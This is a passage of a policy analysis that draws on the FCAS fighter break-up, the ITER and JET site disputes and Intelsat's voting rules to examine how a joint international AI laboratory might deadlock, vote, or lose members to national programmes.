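| Option | When it could be ready | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
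| Join GCAP | 2035 | Britain, Italy and Japan have divided much of the work already and would all have to agree |
| New project with Airbus and other Europeans, perhaps Saab | Early 2040s | Sweden has made no firm promise, and Airbus and Saab would have to settle who leads |
| German national fighter | Before 2040, according to its supporters | Pistorius thinks German industry cannot manage it alone |

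The supporters in the last row are the works council at Airbus's plant in Manching, Bavaria. On 23 November it called on the government to reject GCAP and start a national fighter programme that other countries could join later. The council's chairman, Thomas Pretzl, believes a prototype could fly by 2032 if Germany acts fast, according to Sözcü's *Avrupa'da işler karıştı*. He represents people whose jobs depend on the work, so his estimate may be optimistic.

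Germany is having trouble with its possible new partners for much the same reasons as with France. Its aviation strategy requires a leading or at least a substantial part in designing the next fighter. The Financial Times reported in November that Italy's defence minister wanted Germany to join GCAP only as an observer, which would give it no part in the design. Italy and Japan feared that a fourth partner would slow the project down and take work from their companies. Italy denied trying to keep Germany out and said it had suggested observer status as a quick first step to full membership. In *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, Linnemann (2026) is not sure whether to believe the denial, because Italy and Japan had both reacted coolly to Burnham's offer.

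In Defence24's *Germany to join 6th-gen fighter project*, the defence analyst Maciej Szopa warned that Britain could not risk giving Germany a veto, which he said had often disrupted the Eurofighter. The article also cites a representative of the Italian company Leonardo who said that any new member would have to join by July 2027. Japan was hoping for an answer sooner, by the start of the year.

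At a press conference in Rome on 30 November, Merz was still calling GCAP one of two alternatives, according to Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026).

### Spain's position

On the day the news broke, Economía Digital's *Portazo a España* (2026) reported that Spain was strengthening its own industry to cope with a possible break-up. Three days later, Fernández (2026) wrote in *Espanya continuarà creant un núvol de combat aeri* that Spain would continue with the combat cloud and that its defence ministry had been in contact with Sweden.

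By November Airbus and the Spanish government were defining a new fighter for the early 2040s, according to El Español's *Airbus revela que trabaja con Defensa en un nuevo proyecto de caza* (2026). The head of Airbus in Spain said the project would need other countries and that Spanish industry should have at least as large a part as it had in the Eurofighter. Spain's choices depend heavily on Germany's, because Spain will lose its most likely partner if Germany joins GCAP.

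### One national programme and no clear race

Only one of the three members has returned to a national programme so far. Germany and Spain want new partners because they do not think they can build a fighter alone, or do not want to pay for one by themselves. This fits the fourth step of the deadlock argument, in which a member leaves only if it can do something useful without the others.

Design experience also helps to explain why a joint fighter project survived France's departure in 1985 but the later one ended in 2026. The group that remained in 1985 included Britain, whose industry had long experience of designing fighters. The French Dispatch claims that Airbus has never designed one from scratch on its own. Pretzl would presumably disagree, but the German government also thinks the country needs help. Without Dassault, Germany and Spain had no joint aircraft they could simply finish.

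So far, neither of the former partners seems to have sped up because of the other. France's schedule depends on the nuclear missile, and it would want the aircraft in 2040 whatever Germany did. Germany is in a hurry because GCAP may stop taking members and because its designers need work. The two countries may compete for export orders later.

### The claim that Germany had planned to leave

The French Dispatch argues that the deadlock was a cover, and that Germany and Airbus had prepared their departure and had a replacement ready while publicly blaming the French.

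Some of the evidence fits. Eight companies and a group of Spanish firms can hardly have put Team Gen 6 together in the four days after the news broke, so Airbus must have been preparing for a failure. GCAP's members already regarded Germany as a welcome partner before FCAS officially ended, according to El Español's *Italia reitera su apoyo a Alemania para que se integre* (2026). Merz, who proposed ending the project, had earlier questioned the need for the aircraft. Years before that, Gerhartz had asked for rights that would let Germany use the technology in its own aircraft.

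Germany's behaviour since June fits much less well. If the government had a replacement ready, it is hard to see why it would need until March 2027 to choose one. By then almost ten months will have passed since the break-up, and the longer Germany waits, the less work GCAP will have left to share. Ministry officials preferred Sweden, while Pistorius spoke warmly of working with Britain. On 16 November the head of MTU publicly asked Merz for a quick decision, and Merz, who spoke after him, did not respond, according to finanzen.at's *Industrie fordert Entscheidung über nächstes Kampfflugzeug* (2026). Airbus had a plan but still needed a government to pay for it.

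The preparations are also weaker evidence than they seem. A member losing hope of a settlement will look for alternatives before it leaves, so one would expect Airbus to make plans and German officials to talk to other countries even if the deadlock was the real cause. The welcome from GCAP shows only what its members wanted, so Germany may not have asked to join.

One could make a similar, and in some ways stronger, case against France. Trappier said that France could build the aircraft without Germany. Dassault asked for so much of the work that Airbus was almost bound to refuse. Within four months of the break-up, France had dates for a national prototype, while Germany did not know who its partners would be. But France would have had a good alternative to the joint project whatever its intentions, because Dassault has built French fighters since the Second World War. Its quick start therefore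 does not prove that it planned to leave.

Observers disagree on which country left. Defence24 writes that France withdrew, Lausson that Germany did, and a German newspaper that D'Urso cites called the decision a shared conclusion. Pistorius told French and German members of parliament on 9 November that the companies, not the governments, were to blame. He also said that the founders had paid too much attention to ideology and too little to organisation and contracts. As a minister in one of those governments, he has an interest in this account. The governments, as customers, set the conflicting requirements.

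Documents from before June 2026 could settle much of this.

| Evidence | If the deadlock caused the exit | If Germany had already decided to leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the talks about Team Gen 6 | After the companies had failed to agree on phase 2 | Before serious talks about phase 2 |
| German contacts with GCAP before June | General questions, as insurance | Negotiations over work shares and a date for joining |
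| German position in the spring mediation | New offers, or acceptance of a compromise that Dassault refused | Rejection of terms that Germany had earlier asked for |
| German budget plans for 2026 and 2027 | Money for the demonstrator | Money for a different fighter, or none |

The mediation records would be the best evidence of whether Germany wanted the joint aircraft, because it could have had innocent reasons for any of the other preparations. If Germany had refused even after a mediator offered Airbus equal shares and a say over the flight controls, it would be hard to argue that Germany wanted the aircraft. Refusing an offer of 20% of the work would reveal very little about its intentions.

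It is also possible that both governments were sincere and that no deal could have satisfied both. France needed a carrier aircraft with a nuclear role and a company that could protect its knowledge, while Germany needed a simpler aircraft and a real part in designing it. If so, a better way of resolving disputes would not have saved the fighter, but it might have ended the project in 2021 or 2022, before the partners committed another €3.2 billion.

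## The dispute over where to build the ITER fusion reactor, 2003 to 2005

The partners in the ITER fusion reactor had a finished design and enough money, but they could not agree on where to build it. From December 2003 to June 2005, the six partners were split evenly between a site in France and one in Japan. None of them left or started a rival reactor.

ITER is an experiment to test whether nuclear fusion can be a practical source of energy. The reactor is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold hydrogen at about 150 million degrees, hot enough for its atoms to fuse and release energy. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts, ten times the power used to heat the hydrogen. A later reactor called DEMO would be the prototype power plant. The European Commission (2004) estimated that ITER would cost €4.57 billion to build, and about €10 billion to build and run over 35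 years.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for a joint fusion project in 1985. Euratom, Japan, Russia and the United States worked on the design together until the United States left in the late 1990s. The other three stayed, and in November 2001 they opened talks with Canada about building the reactor, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006). The United States did not build a reactor of that size by itself. It rejoined in February 2003, when China also joined, and South Korea followed in June.

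The American return made the choice of site harder because it split the parties three to three. The United States and South Korea supported Japan, while China and Russia supported the European Union, which Euratom represented in the talks. Without the United States, the European side would have had a majority of three to two.

### Eighteen months without a decision

The EU proposed Cadarache, a large energy research centre in southern France. Japan proposed Rokkasho, an industrial site with a long history of nuclear work in the north of its main island. In early December 2003 the delegations worked out how to cover the cost at either site. Their ministers met on 20 December in Reston, near Washington, hoping to choose one. Instead they announced that both sites were excellent and needed further study. Canada pulled out of the project three days later, as New Scientist (2004) reported.

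Each side then tried to win over one of the other's supporters, which would have given it a majority of four to two. But the partners wanted a unanimous decision because the project depended on contributions from all of them.

They also asked the two candidates some thirty technical questions. Critics of Cadarache pointed out that lorries would have to carry very large components about 100 kilometres from the harbour, and both sides argued about earthquakes. The answers did not help much, since either site would have been good enough. When officials met in Vienna in February 2004, they could not agree on any of three compromise proposals.

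In June the two candidates tried to outbid each other. According to *ITER Still Stuck* (2004), Japan offered to raise its share of the construction cost from 48% to 50% and to pay half the cost of an $800 million fusion facility in Europe. The EU reportedly matched the offer, but the partners were as divided as before.

There was also talk of the EU or Japan building a reactor alone. In January a Commission spokesman told New Scientist that this would be extremely expensive but that the EU could find the money. Around the same time, there were reports that Japan might develop its own reactor if Rokkasho lost. When CORDIS News asked about these reports for *Final ITER decision pencilled in for March*, the Commission replied that nobody had officially confirmed them and that Japan was free to develop its own reactor.

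### Europe's threat to build with fewer partners

In November 2004 the EU made this talk formal policy. The Commission asked member governments to change its negotiating instructions. It still wanted all six partners to agree on Cadarache, but if they did not, the EU would build ITER there "in the broadest possible partnership". Ministers approved the change unanimously on 26 November, according to Times Higher Education's *ITER* (2004). *Europe prepares to go for fusion alone* (Butler, 2004) reported that they wanted the legal agreements ready by the following June.

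The obvious partners were China and Russia. In an account published twenty years later, ITER describes the proposal as "part threat, part actual prospect".

An example with invented numbers shows how an EU threat to build the reactor without Japan could change Japan's decision, even if the compensation on offer stayed the same. Suppose hosting the reactor is worth 100 to Japan and being a well-compensated partner is worth 60. If Japan rejects compensation and the EU does not give in, the talks drag on and Japan gets a similar deal later, worth 50 because of the delay. Japan should then hold out if it thinks the chance that the EU will give in is above 20%. If the EU would instead build the reactor without Japan, leaving Japan with something worth only 10, Japan should hold out only if it thinks that chance is above about 56%.

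The EU's threat to build ITER without Japan could work only if Japan believed it. The partners already had a complete design, and the EU had a site and two supporters, but the EU also needed money. If Japan, the United States and South Korea had each withheld a 10% contribution, the EU would have had to find another €1.4 billion or so. France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland had volunteered to pay more, and Physics Today's *Barring ITER Site Consensus, Europe Will Forge Ahead* (2005) concluded that the EU could afford to build ITER without Japan and its backers.

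Japan was not convinced at first. Satoru Ohtake, the director of fusion energy at its science ministry, suspected that the EU was only trying to raise the stakes. "If they think this will put pressure on us, they are wrong," he told Butler. The EU had also weakened its threat when Achilleas Mitsos, the Commission's director general for research, said publicly that it would be a failure if Japan did not take part. An observer close to the talks told Physics Today that the Europeans had made a serious mistake by assuming that Japan would back out, and had only upset the Japanese.

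### The settlement of June 2005

On 12 April 2005 the European commissioner for science, Janez Potočnik, and the Japanese science minister, Noriaki Nakayama, said they were doing everything to reach a decision before the G8 summit in July. The EU and Japan then agreed on what the host and the losing candidate would each get. The Ministerial Meeting for ITER's *Joint Paper* (2005), dated 5 May at the foot of its first page, sets out these terms for "the Host" and "the non-Host" without naming either.

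This was a concession to Japan. Ohtake had complained during the winter that the EU refused to discuss the two roles separately from the site. A government that might get either role has a reason to make both acceptable, although by May the negotiators probably had a good idea which side would get which role.

On 28 June ministers from all six partners met in Moscow and chose Cadarache. Their joint declaration, published by Japan's science ministry (MEXT 2005), names Euratom as host and Japan as non-host.

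| | EU (host) | Japan (non-host) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction cost | 50%, plus preparation of the site | 10%, like each of the other four |
| Contracts for components | 40% | 20% |
| Staff | 40% | 20% |
| Director general | Supports a suitable Japanese candidate | Puts forward the candidate |
| Broader Approach | Pays €339 million | Pays €339 million |
| DEMO, if countries build it together | Supports Japan's bid | May bid to host it |

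The Broader Approach was a separate programme of fusion research that the EU and Japan would run together in Japan. Japan could choose the projects from a list that included a smaller tokamak, a computing centre, a centre for running ITER experiments remotely and a facility for testing materials. The idea predated the Reston meeting but became much more useful after it. The partners could build ITER at only one site, but they could divide research money, contracts and posts in any proportion.

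The Commission estimated the construction cost at €4.57 billion. Japan would pay a tenth of that, about €457 million, and its companies would supply components worth twice as much. The contracts the EU gave up and its payment to the Broader Approach came to about €800 million, or 17% of the construction cost. The EU's real loss was probably smaller, because it could provide part of its Broader Approach contribution as equipment from European companies.

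The EU also accepted a voting system that would stop it from dominating the ITER council. During construction, the EU would have three votes and each other partner one. After India joined in December 2005, this made nine votes in total, and a decision needed six. The EU, China and Russia would have had only five votes together, so this system would not have settled the original dispute even if the partners had already adopted it.

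### How much the threat contributed

The EU does not seem to have got a cheaper deal by threatening to go ahead. Physics Today described an autumn 2004 plan in which the EU would have paid 58% of ITER's construction cost, Japan 18% and the other four 10% each. These shares added up to 116%, and the extra 16% would have gone to fusion facilities in Japan. In the final settlement, the EU and Japan paid almost the same shares, about 57% and 17% of the construction cost, counting their contributions to both ITER and the Broader Approach.

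This is roughly what the outside option principle predicts. Building at Cadarache with two partners seems to have been better for the EU than losing the site, so it could credibly refuse Rokkasho. But building there with all five partners would have been better still, so the EU had good reason to make concessions to keep Japan in the project.

It is harder to tell whether the threat made Japan give up the site. According to ITER's account, the proposal had a "sobering effect", and senior politicians, some of them heads of state, then joined the talks. In Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005), Yasuo Shimomura, who led the international ITER team, said that Japan conceded because it really wanted ITER, and that further delay would have seriously harmed the project and fusion research. Both explanations may be right, since a government that badly wants a reactor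 has the most to fear from being excluded. But seven months passed between the threat and the settlement, and the promise to decide before the G8 summit may have mattered as much.

The EU threatened to continue the joint project with a smaller group, not to return to a national programme. This kind of threat may be more useful in a deadlocked laboratory, because a member can carry it out without giving up all its partners. The ITER case is weaker evidence about what would happen once a laboratory was running, since the partners were still negotiating the founding treaty and did not yet have a partly built reactor or staff whose jobs depended on the next vote.

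### The earlier quarrel over JET

Euratom's members had already disputed the site of a smaller tokamak, the Joint European Torus (JET), from 1975 to 1977. A joint team under the French engineer Paul-Henri Rebut had been designing it since 1973 at Culham, a British fusion laboratory near Oxford. The candidate sites included Culham, Garching in Germany, Cadarache, and Euratom's centre at Ispra in Italy.

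The Commission wanted to build at Ispra. Britain, France and Germany objected, and the British government argued that Ispra had no relevant experience. The ministers did make progress on funding, provisionally agreeing in October 1976 that Euratom would pay 80%, the host 10% and the national laboratories 10%. The host would also prepare the site at its own expense.

To end the deadlock, the Commission also proposed that it would choose the site itself if the ministers had not done so by the end of the year (Hansard, 1976). It would act on a recommendation that needed a two-thirds majority in the project's council. Britain refused, arguing that ministers should not hand over such an important decision. It may also have expected to lose, because the Commission still preferred Ispra. The dispute went on for almost ten months after the proposed deadline.

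By the end of March 1977 only Culham and Garching were left, but some members now insisted on settling the management structure first. British MPs suspected that smaller countries were punishing Britain for rejecting a deal on farm prices. The minister, Alex Eadie, replied that the government had been assured that farm policy had nothing to do with it (Hansard (1977)).

Meanwhile the design team shrank from 53 members in April 1976 to 48 in July. The Commission kept extending the team's funding a few months at a time, first to the end of 1976, then to June 1977 and then to September. In the summer of 1977 Europhysics News (1977) called this a "hand to mouth existence" and doubted that the team would put up with it indefinitely. The engineers were on secondment from national laboratories that paid their basic salaries, so they could wait, but they could also easily go home. Leaving would have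 been a mild form of defection, even though no government had decided to withdraw.

In October officials worked out the management and staffing arrangements, and the foreign ministers accepted them. That month terrorists hijacked a German airliner to Mogadishu, and Britain helped Germany free the hostages. The research ministers chose Culham on 25 October. *The Joint European Torus* (Sheffield, 1983) includes the hijacking in its chronology of the project. German gratitude may have helped Britain, but the agreement on management had already removed one of the two obstacles.

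Sheffield, an American fusion scientist, wrote that the disagreement had "nearly eliminated the project". He advised others to avoid requiring unanimity if they could, and to remember that a site only has to be good enough. JET began operating on schedule in 1983.

National programmes were a real alternative for researchers during the dispute, though not for building a machine of JET's size. Britain, Germany, France and Italy all had their own tokamaks, according to Europhysics News (1975), and Germany was building a new one at Garching. In February 1977, because the ministers could not agree on a site for JET, the British MP John Osborn asked the energy secretary, Tony Benn, to plan a British-based fusion programme at Culham with other countries. Benn replied that he was still negotiating (Hansard (1977)). The existing national work also made it less risky to wait for a decision.

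### Why nobody built a rival reactor

In both disputes, cost was one reason to stay in the joint project. Arthur Palmer, another British MP, argued in 1976 that no single Community country could probably afford a big enough fusion programme. ITER was much more expensive than JET, and even the EU wanted partners for it. Japan might have been able to build a reactor alone, but it would have had to pay for the whole machine instead of a tenth of it.

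The countries with the largest fusion programmes were also all in the ITER talks, so no outside competitor was about to build a working power plant while they argued. Raymond Orbach, the American official in charge of the project, said in 2005 that the United States was restructuring its domestic fusion programme around ITER, which made that programme more dependent on the project's success.

The benefits were also decades away. Orbach thought that fusion power plants could start operating by 2050. A dispute of eighteen months might delay this until 2051 or 2052, but a fusion plant would still be worth nearly as much. In the stopping rule, c was therefore low enough for the members to go on talking, though the shrinking JET team and Shimomura's warning show that it was not zero.

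The members also expected to share what they learned, and the ITER agreement provides for equal treatment in access to information and intellectual property. Japan could therefore lose the site and still get the results. Hosting mainly brought jobs, contracts and prestige, and the EU could partly compensate Japan for losing these with posts and money.

Only some of this would hold for a joint AI laboratory. Cost would probably still keep many smaller members from leaving, but it would be much less of an obstacle for the United States or China, or for a country with a company like Mistral.

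Companies already sell frontier models, so a joint AI laboratory would have outside competitors from its first day unless a treaty stopped them. A member that left could also use or sell a national model as soon as it was ready, rather than waiting decades for the benefits. The members of a deadlocked laboratory would therefore have much less reason to wait eighteen months than the ITER partners had.

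Sharing the results would be easier, because every member could have a copy of the model weights. But extra posts and contracts would not protect the other members if the host seized the data centre, so a dispute over the site could be harder to settle with compensation than the one over ITER.

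## Joint AI laboratories proposed and founded: votes, rival programmes and terms of leaving

Most plans for a joint AI laboratory include little about what happens when the members disagree. The philosopher William MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, is an exception. It includes a draft treaty with voting shares and a list of the decisions that need a large majority, so readers can work out who could block each decision.

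### Votes in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill modelled his plan on Intelsat, the satellite organisation whose position in the market worried France in 1970. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that keep to the rules, whether or not they are members. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none.

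Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds. The United States could block any of these, because everyone else together has only 48%, but it would need another 14.7 points to pass one. If only the other founders supported it, it would need all eight, since the nine together hold 67%. Without one founder of average share, just under 1.9%, the rest would have 65.1%, which is too little.

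On this count, one small ally could block a major decision until newer members had enough votes to replace its own. But this depends heavily on whether the total includes unsold shares or shares held by non-voting companies, which MacAskill does not specify.

| Shares that count towards the total | United States | All nine founders | Can the United States pass a major decision alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
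| All equity, sold or unsold | 52% | 67% | No |
| The founders' shares and the 10% for countries that keep to the rules | 67.5% | 87% | Yes |
| The founders' shares only | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

The summary of the plan would solve this problem by also requiring two thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, to agree to any major decision. The United States would then always need five allies, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty leaves this requirement out, which may be an oversight in what MacAskill calls work in progress, but under the treaty as drafted the allies might have no say at all.

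### Where this laboratory could get stuck

The list of major decisions does not include the budget or the start of a larger training run, so the United States could settle both alone, as long as the run complied with a safety policy that the members would have to adopt by a two-thirds majority. The members could fight over budgets for years, as ELDO's did, only if the American government itself was undecided.

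A deadlock is more likely over a finished model, because deploying it or releasing its weights requires two thirds of the votes. By contrast, an applicant that pays and accepts the rules is admitted unless two thirds vote to keep it out.

Enforcing the treaty also takes two thirds of the vote, so the United States could veto any action against itself. To guard against an American takeover, MacAskill gives the allies some protection that does not depend on votes. Half of the computers would be in other founders' countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches that shut down the data centres. The laboratory would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could read them without six founders' consent. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the same plan with fuller notes, suggests Shamir's secret sharing, in which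 any six of the nine parts recover the secret but five reveal nothing about it.

Britain had no such protections in 1946, when Congress cut it off from the atomic designs. But these protections would also create new ways to block the laboratory. Four founders could keep a stored model locked by refusing to use their parts of the key. If one government could operate a kill switch alone, an ally with less than 2% of the votes could stop all the work. Doing so over a budget or a licence would be reckless, but a government might win concessions just by threatening it.

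MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the shared switches. In a weaker version of the plan, each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The American chips would then keep running no matter what the allies did.

### Leaving MacAskill's laboratory

Members would need the organisation's approval to train a model outside the laboratory using more than 10²⁷ operations. They would also have to accept oversight to check that they were not giving the model the ability to automate much of AI research. The organisation could change the limit as algorithms improved.

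A training run of 10²⁷ operations would use fifty times as much compute as Belfield estimates GPT-4 took to train, so a member could keep a substantial hedging programme without seeking approval. Approval for larger runs is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently use its majority to approve its own larger runs, although the oversight would still apply.

Even without a separate national programme, the United States would have some protection if the members fell out. The laboratory would hire one or more companies to develop its models (MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). After a split, an American contractor would still employ the engineers, and half of the computers would be in the United States.

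The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. It treats non-members much more harshly if they train frontier models without permission, so what a member would lose by leaving depends on whether it then did so.

| | Member | Outsider that keeps to the rules | Outsider that breaks them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profits | A share in proportion to its investment, plus the outsiders' share | A small share | None |
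| Influence over decisions | Yes | Not promised | None |
| Right to buy frontier chips | Yes | Not promised | None |
| Paid access to the laboratory's open-access models | Yes | Yes | None |
| Trade in AI products | Yes | Yes | None |

A member that left and built nothing large would move to the middle column and keep much of what it had, while one that left to train its own frontier model would move to the last column. In the stopping rule, K would therefore be fairly low for a member that only wanted to leave and very high for one that wanted to race. If the aim is to prevent national programmes, this is better than imposing heavy losses on every member that leaves.

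The penalty is less convincing against the United States. Its former partners would have to give up AI trade with the country that has most of the world's AI compute. They would have some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories cannot yet replace. MacAskill suggests that allies could threaten to withhold such machines or sell them to China while negotiating the treaty. They could make the same threat later, but carrying it out would hurt their own companies too. They would also need two thirds of the votes to declare the United States in breach, and the draft does not specify what happens to the votes of a country that has left.

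### How the real Intelsat voted

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain where the idea came from in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%.

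For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% together, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. The three non-European allies could then provide those votes, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

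The rule covered much of what could have halted the work, but not a deadlock caused by the United States, which kept its veto. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, and in 1969 the system reached every inhabited continent. MacAskill's AGI treaty has no similar time limit.

In the early 1960s, the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they did not have the technology. They accepted the American terms partly because these were temporary. Everyone expected Europe to be in a stronger position when the members negotiated the permanent agreement.

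Those talks began in February 1969, and the new agreement took effect four years later. It capped the American share of the votes at 40%, and by 1979 the American company COMSAT had handed over management of the system. The 1964 agreement had ruled out separate regional systems. The United States wanted to keep this ban, but the new agreement included a procedure for setting up such systems.

Intelsat began to compete with domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and with regional ones, such as Eutelsat and Arabsat, in the 1980s. In the 1990s it lost much of its telephone business to fibre-optic cables. The competition forced prices down, and rich countries lost interest in a global public system. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

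Intelsat's members built these separate systems once they had the technology and a use for it. Intelsat was working well when the first ones appeared, so deadlock was not the cause. Armed forces already had their own classified satellites. A treaty that restricts national AI programmes might likewise hold only while most members cannot build a frontier model.

MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary. The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A member that expected to bargain harder in those talks would have a good reason to expand its national programme beforehand, even if the laboratory had never failed to reach a decision.

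### A joint laboratory for the United States and China

Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, either government could probably block almost anything. They set out no voting rules, but with two equal members, a proposal needs both votes to pass unless someone has a casting vote.

The proposed laboratory, named "OpenSeek" after OpenAI and DeepSeek, would remove one likely cause of disputes by training one base model and then adjusting it separately for each country's politics and values. The two governments would not have to agree on how a chatbot should describe Taiwan, but they would still have to agree on the base model, including its size and what to do if it turned out to be dangerous.

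Under Goldstein and Salib's proposal, both governments would put their AI investments into OpenSeek, which would hire the best researchers and have the world's largest stock of compute. They do not propose closing other laboratories, so OpenSeek would have competitors in both countries and could lose its lead.

Suppose OpenSeek is deadlocked for a year and an American company overtakes it. China joined so that the United States would not have better models, and now the United States has them. Access to OpenSeek's old model is worth much less to China. Leaving also becomes more attractive to the American government, because it can turn to the company with the best model. If a Chinese company had overtaken OpenSeek, the positions would be reversed. One release by an outside competitor could therefore give both members a reason to leave in the same week, whereas in the worked example a member's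 patience ran out slowly as it lost hope of a settlement.

The break-up would leave each country with more knowledge than it started with. Goldstein and Salib want the American and Chinese researchers to share ideas freely, which a private company would try to prevent. Each team could then use at home what it had learned from the other, as the British did after Los Alamos and Montreal. Goldstein and Salib do not say where the computers would be, so it is unclear which country would lose more of them.

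The greatest danger of leaving would be the race that followed. Goldstein and Salib fear that a country falling behind might attack its rival before the rival gained an overwhelming military advantage. That should make both governments very reluctant to leave. But a government that expects its partner to leave anyway will not avoid the race by staying, and may decide it is safer to leave first.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that neither country would agree to stop developing advanced AI, because the civilian benefits are too great. If they are right, neither would stop after a break-up either. Separate programmes did not lead to a race in the British atomic case or the fighter project, but they would be much more likely to lead to one here.

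### A partnership of middle-sized economies

The November 2025 blueprint by Popa-Fabre and colleagues leaves the voting rules and exit terms to the founding members. Popa-Fabre and colleagues want the partnership to avoid long searches for consensus. Governments would oversee it, but its appointed leaders would be free to run it. A director could presumably choose between two research projects without asking the members to vote.

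The governments would still have to agree on funding, and do so often. The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to over $20 billion. It warns that the method behind these figures has significant limitations. But even if costs rise half as fast, the members would have to renegotiate the budget for each new generation of models, and a reluctant government could refuse each time.

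The blueprint compares four ways for such a country to get advanced AI:

- **Buying access to closed models** is cheap at first, but the supplier can restrict or cut off the service.
- **Using open models**, whose weights anyone can download, costs little but leaves the country behind the frontier.
- **Supporting a national company** is expensive, and the authors expect it to fall behind too.
- **Joining a partnership** spreads the costs and could reach the frontier.

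A member could also fall back on the first two if the partnership stalled. The paper estimates that the open models of 2025 were generally more than six months behind closed ones, but only about three months behind in certain abilities. It describes relying on such models as dangerous, partly because governments may stop companies from publishing the most capable ones. A government that had just paid for a year of idle chips might take that risk. Many members would therefore probably respond to a deadlock by becoming customers of American or Chinese companies rather than by starting national programmes.

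A few members could build something alone, and the partnership would make it fairly easy for them to leave. The partnership would have a few shared sites and use computers in its members' own countries, and national companies would adapt the joint models and build products with them. A member that left would keep its computers and companies. It would lose its partners' money and perhaps its licence for the models, depending on terms the founders have yet to choose. The other members would find it hard to stop its engineers from using what they had learned, because AI developers protect their methods mainly through secrecy, not patents.

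According to the paper, the investment would be useful even if the partnership never reached the frontier, since the members would still have data centres and trained people. This makes joining less risky, but it also means that a member would lose less by leaving.

### Rules from high-containment laboratories

Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in October 2025, compare a joint laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project" run by one country. A member with enough chips and engineers could pursue such a national project instead of staying in the joint laboratory.

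Proposals for joint AI laboratories draw on high-containment pathogen laboratories for ways of making decisions as well as working procedures. Researchers there normally need approval before they begin a dangerous experiment. If a joint AI laboratory required similar approval before switching on a new model, a split vote would leave the model off, which would suit only the members that had joined for safety.

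Cass-Beggs and colleagues also consider how to keep research secrets from leaking. Strict secrecy could make leaving less attractive, because engineers who had worked on only one part of a model would be of limited use to a national programme. Similar secrecy under Groves slowed the British after the war but did not stop them.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative is smaller than any of these plans, but governments have actually announced it. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland are behind it, and the European Commission supports it. According to the Élysée, it will combine public computing capacity with private investment.

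Libnanews reports that the French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD and the German computing company Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million over five years. This is a mixture of money, computing time and help from engineers, and the communiqué does not specify how much will be cash.

The seven governments are considering whether to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 graphics processors running day and night, fewer than half as many as Popa-Fabre and colleagues count in the German supercomputer Jupiter. If the processors were similar to Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year. Under MacAskill's treaty, a single country could use that much on one model without permission.

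The laboratory may not want to spend all its resources on one model. It plans to study models of the physical world, new training methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. A deadlock over these subjects would be less urgent than one over a frontier chatbot, because the commercial results are further away.

### Who could block the European laboratory

The seven governments are setting up two organisations. A European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a public body, will combine the countries' computing time. The laboratory, a non-profit European company with the consortium as its shareholder, will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. A committee of scientists and entrepreneurs, who do not represent their governments, will help to choose the laboratory's director and first research topics.

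This separation should keep the governments out of many disputes. Unlike ELDO's members, they will not run parts of the work themselves, and a minister who disliked a project would have no direct way to stop it. The governments could still disagree over how much computing time to provide, whom to admit, or how the consortium should use its powers as shareholder.

Nobody can yet tell whether one government could block such a decision. The states are still preparing the consortium, and each has to complete national procedures before joining. The consortium's statutes will have to set the voting rules and the terms for leaving. If they require unanimity, Luxembourg will be able to stop a decision that the other six want. If votes are weighted by computing time, two or three large contributors may be able to do the same.

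Each country's exact contribution is also undecided, according to Paperjam's *IA*. The governments may find it easier to agree on voting rules before they know who will pay the most.

### National plans alongside the European laboratory

The members have continued their own AI work alongside the joint laboratory. Poland's digital ministry treats the laboratory as part of a wider effort that includes AI computing centres and Polish language models, according to Super Express.

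At the summit where the governments launched the laboratory, the French AI company Mistral and ASML announced that they would develop European computing capacity for the latest generation of AI models. HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*, which draws on AFP reports, also mentions about thirty other company projects worth more than €3 billion in total. Mistral already runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres but has not kept up with OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to KSL's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*.

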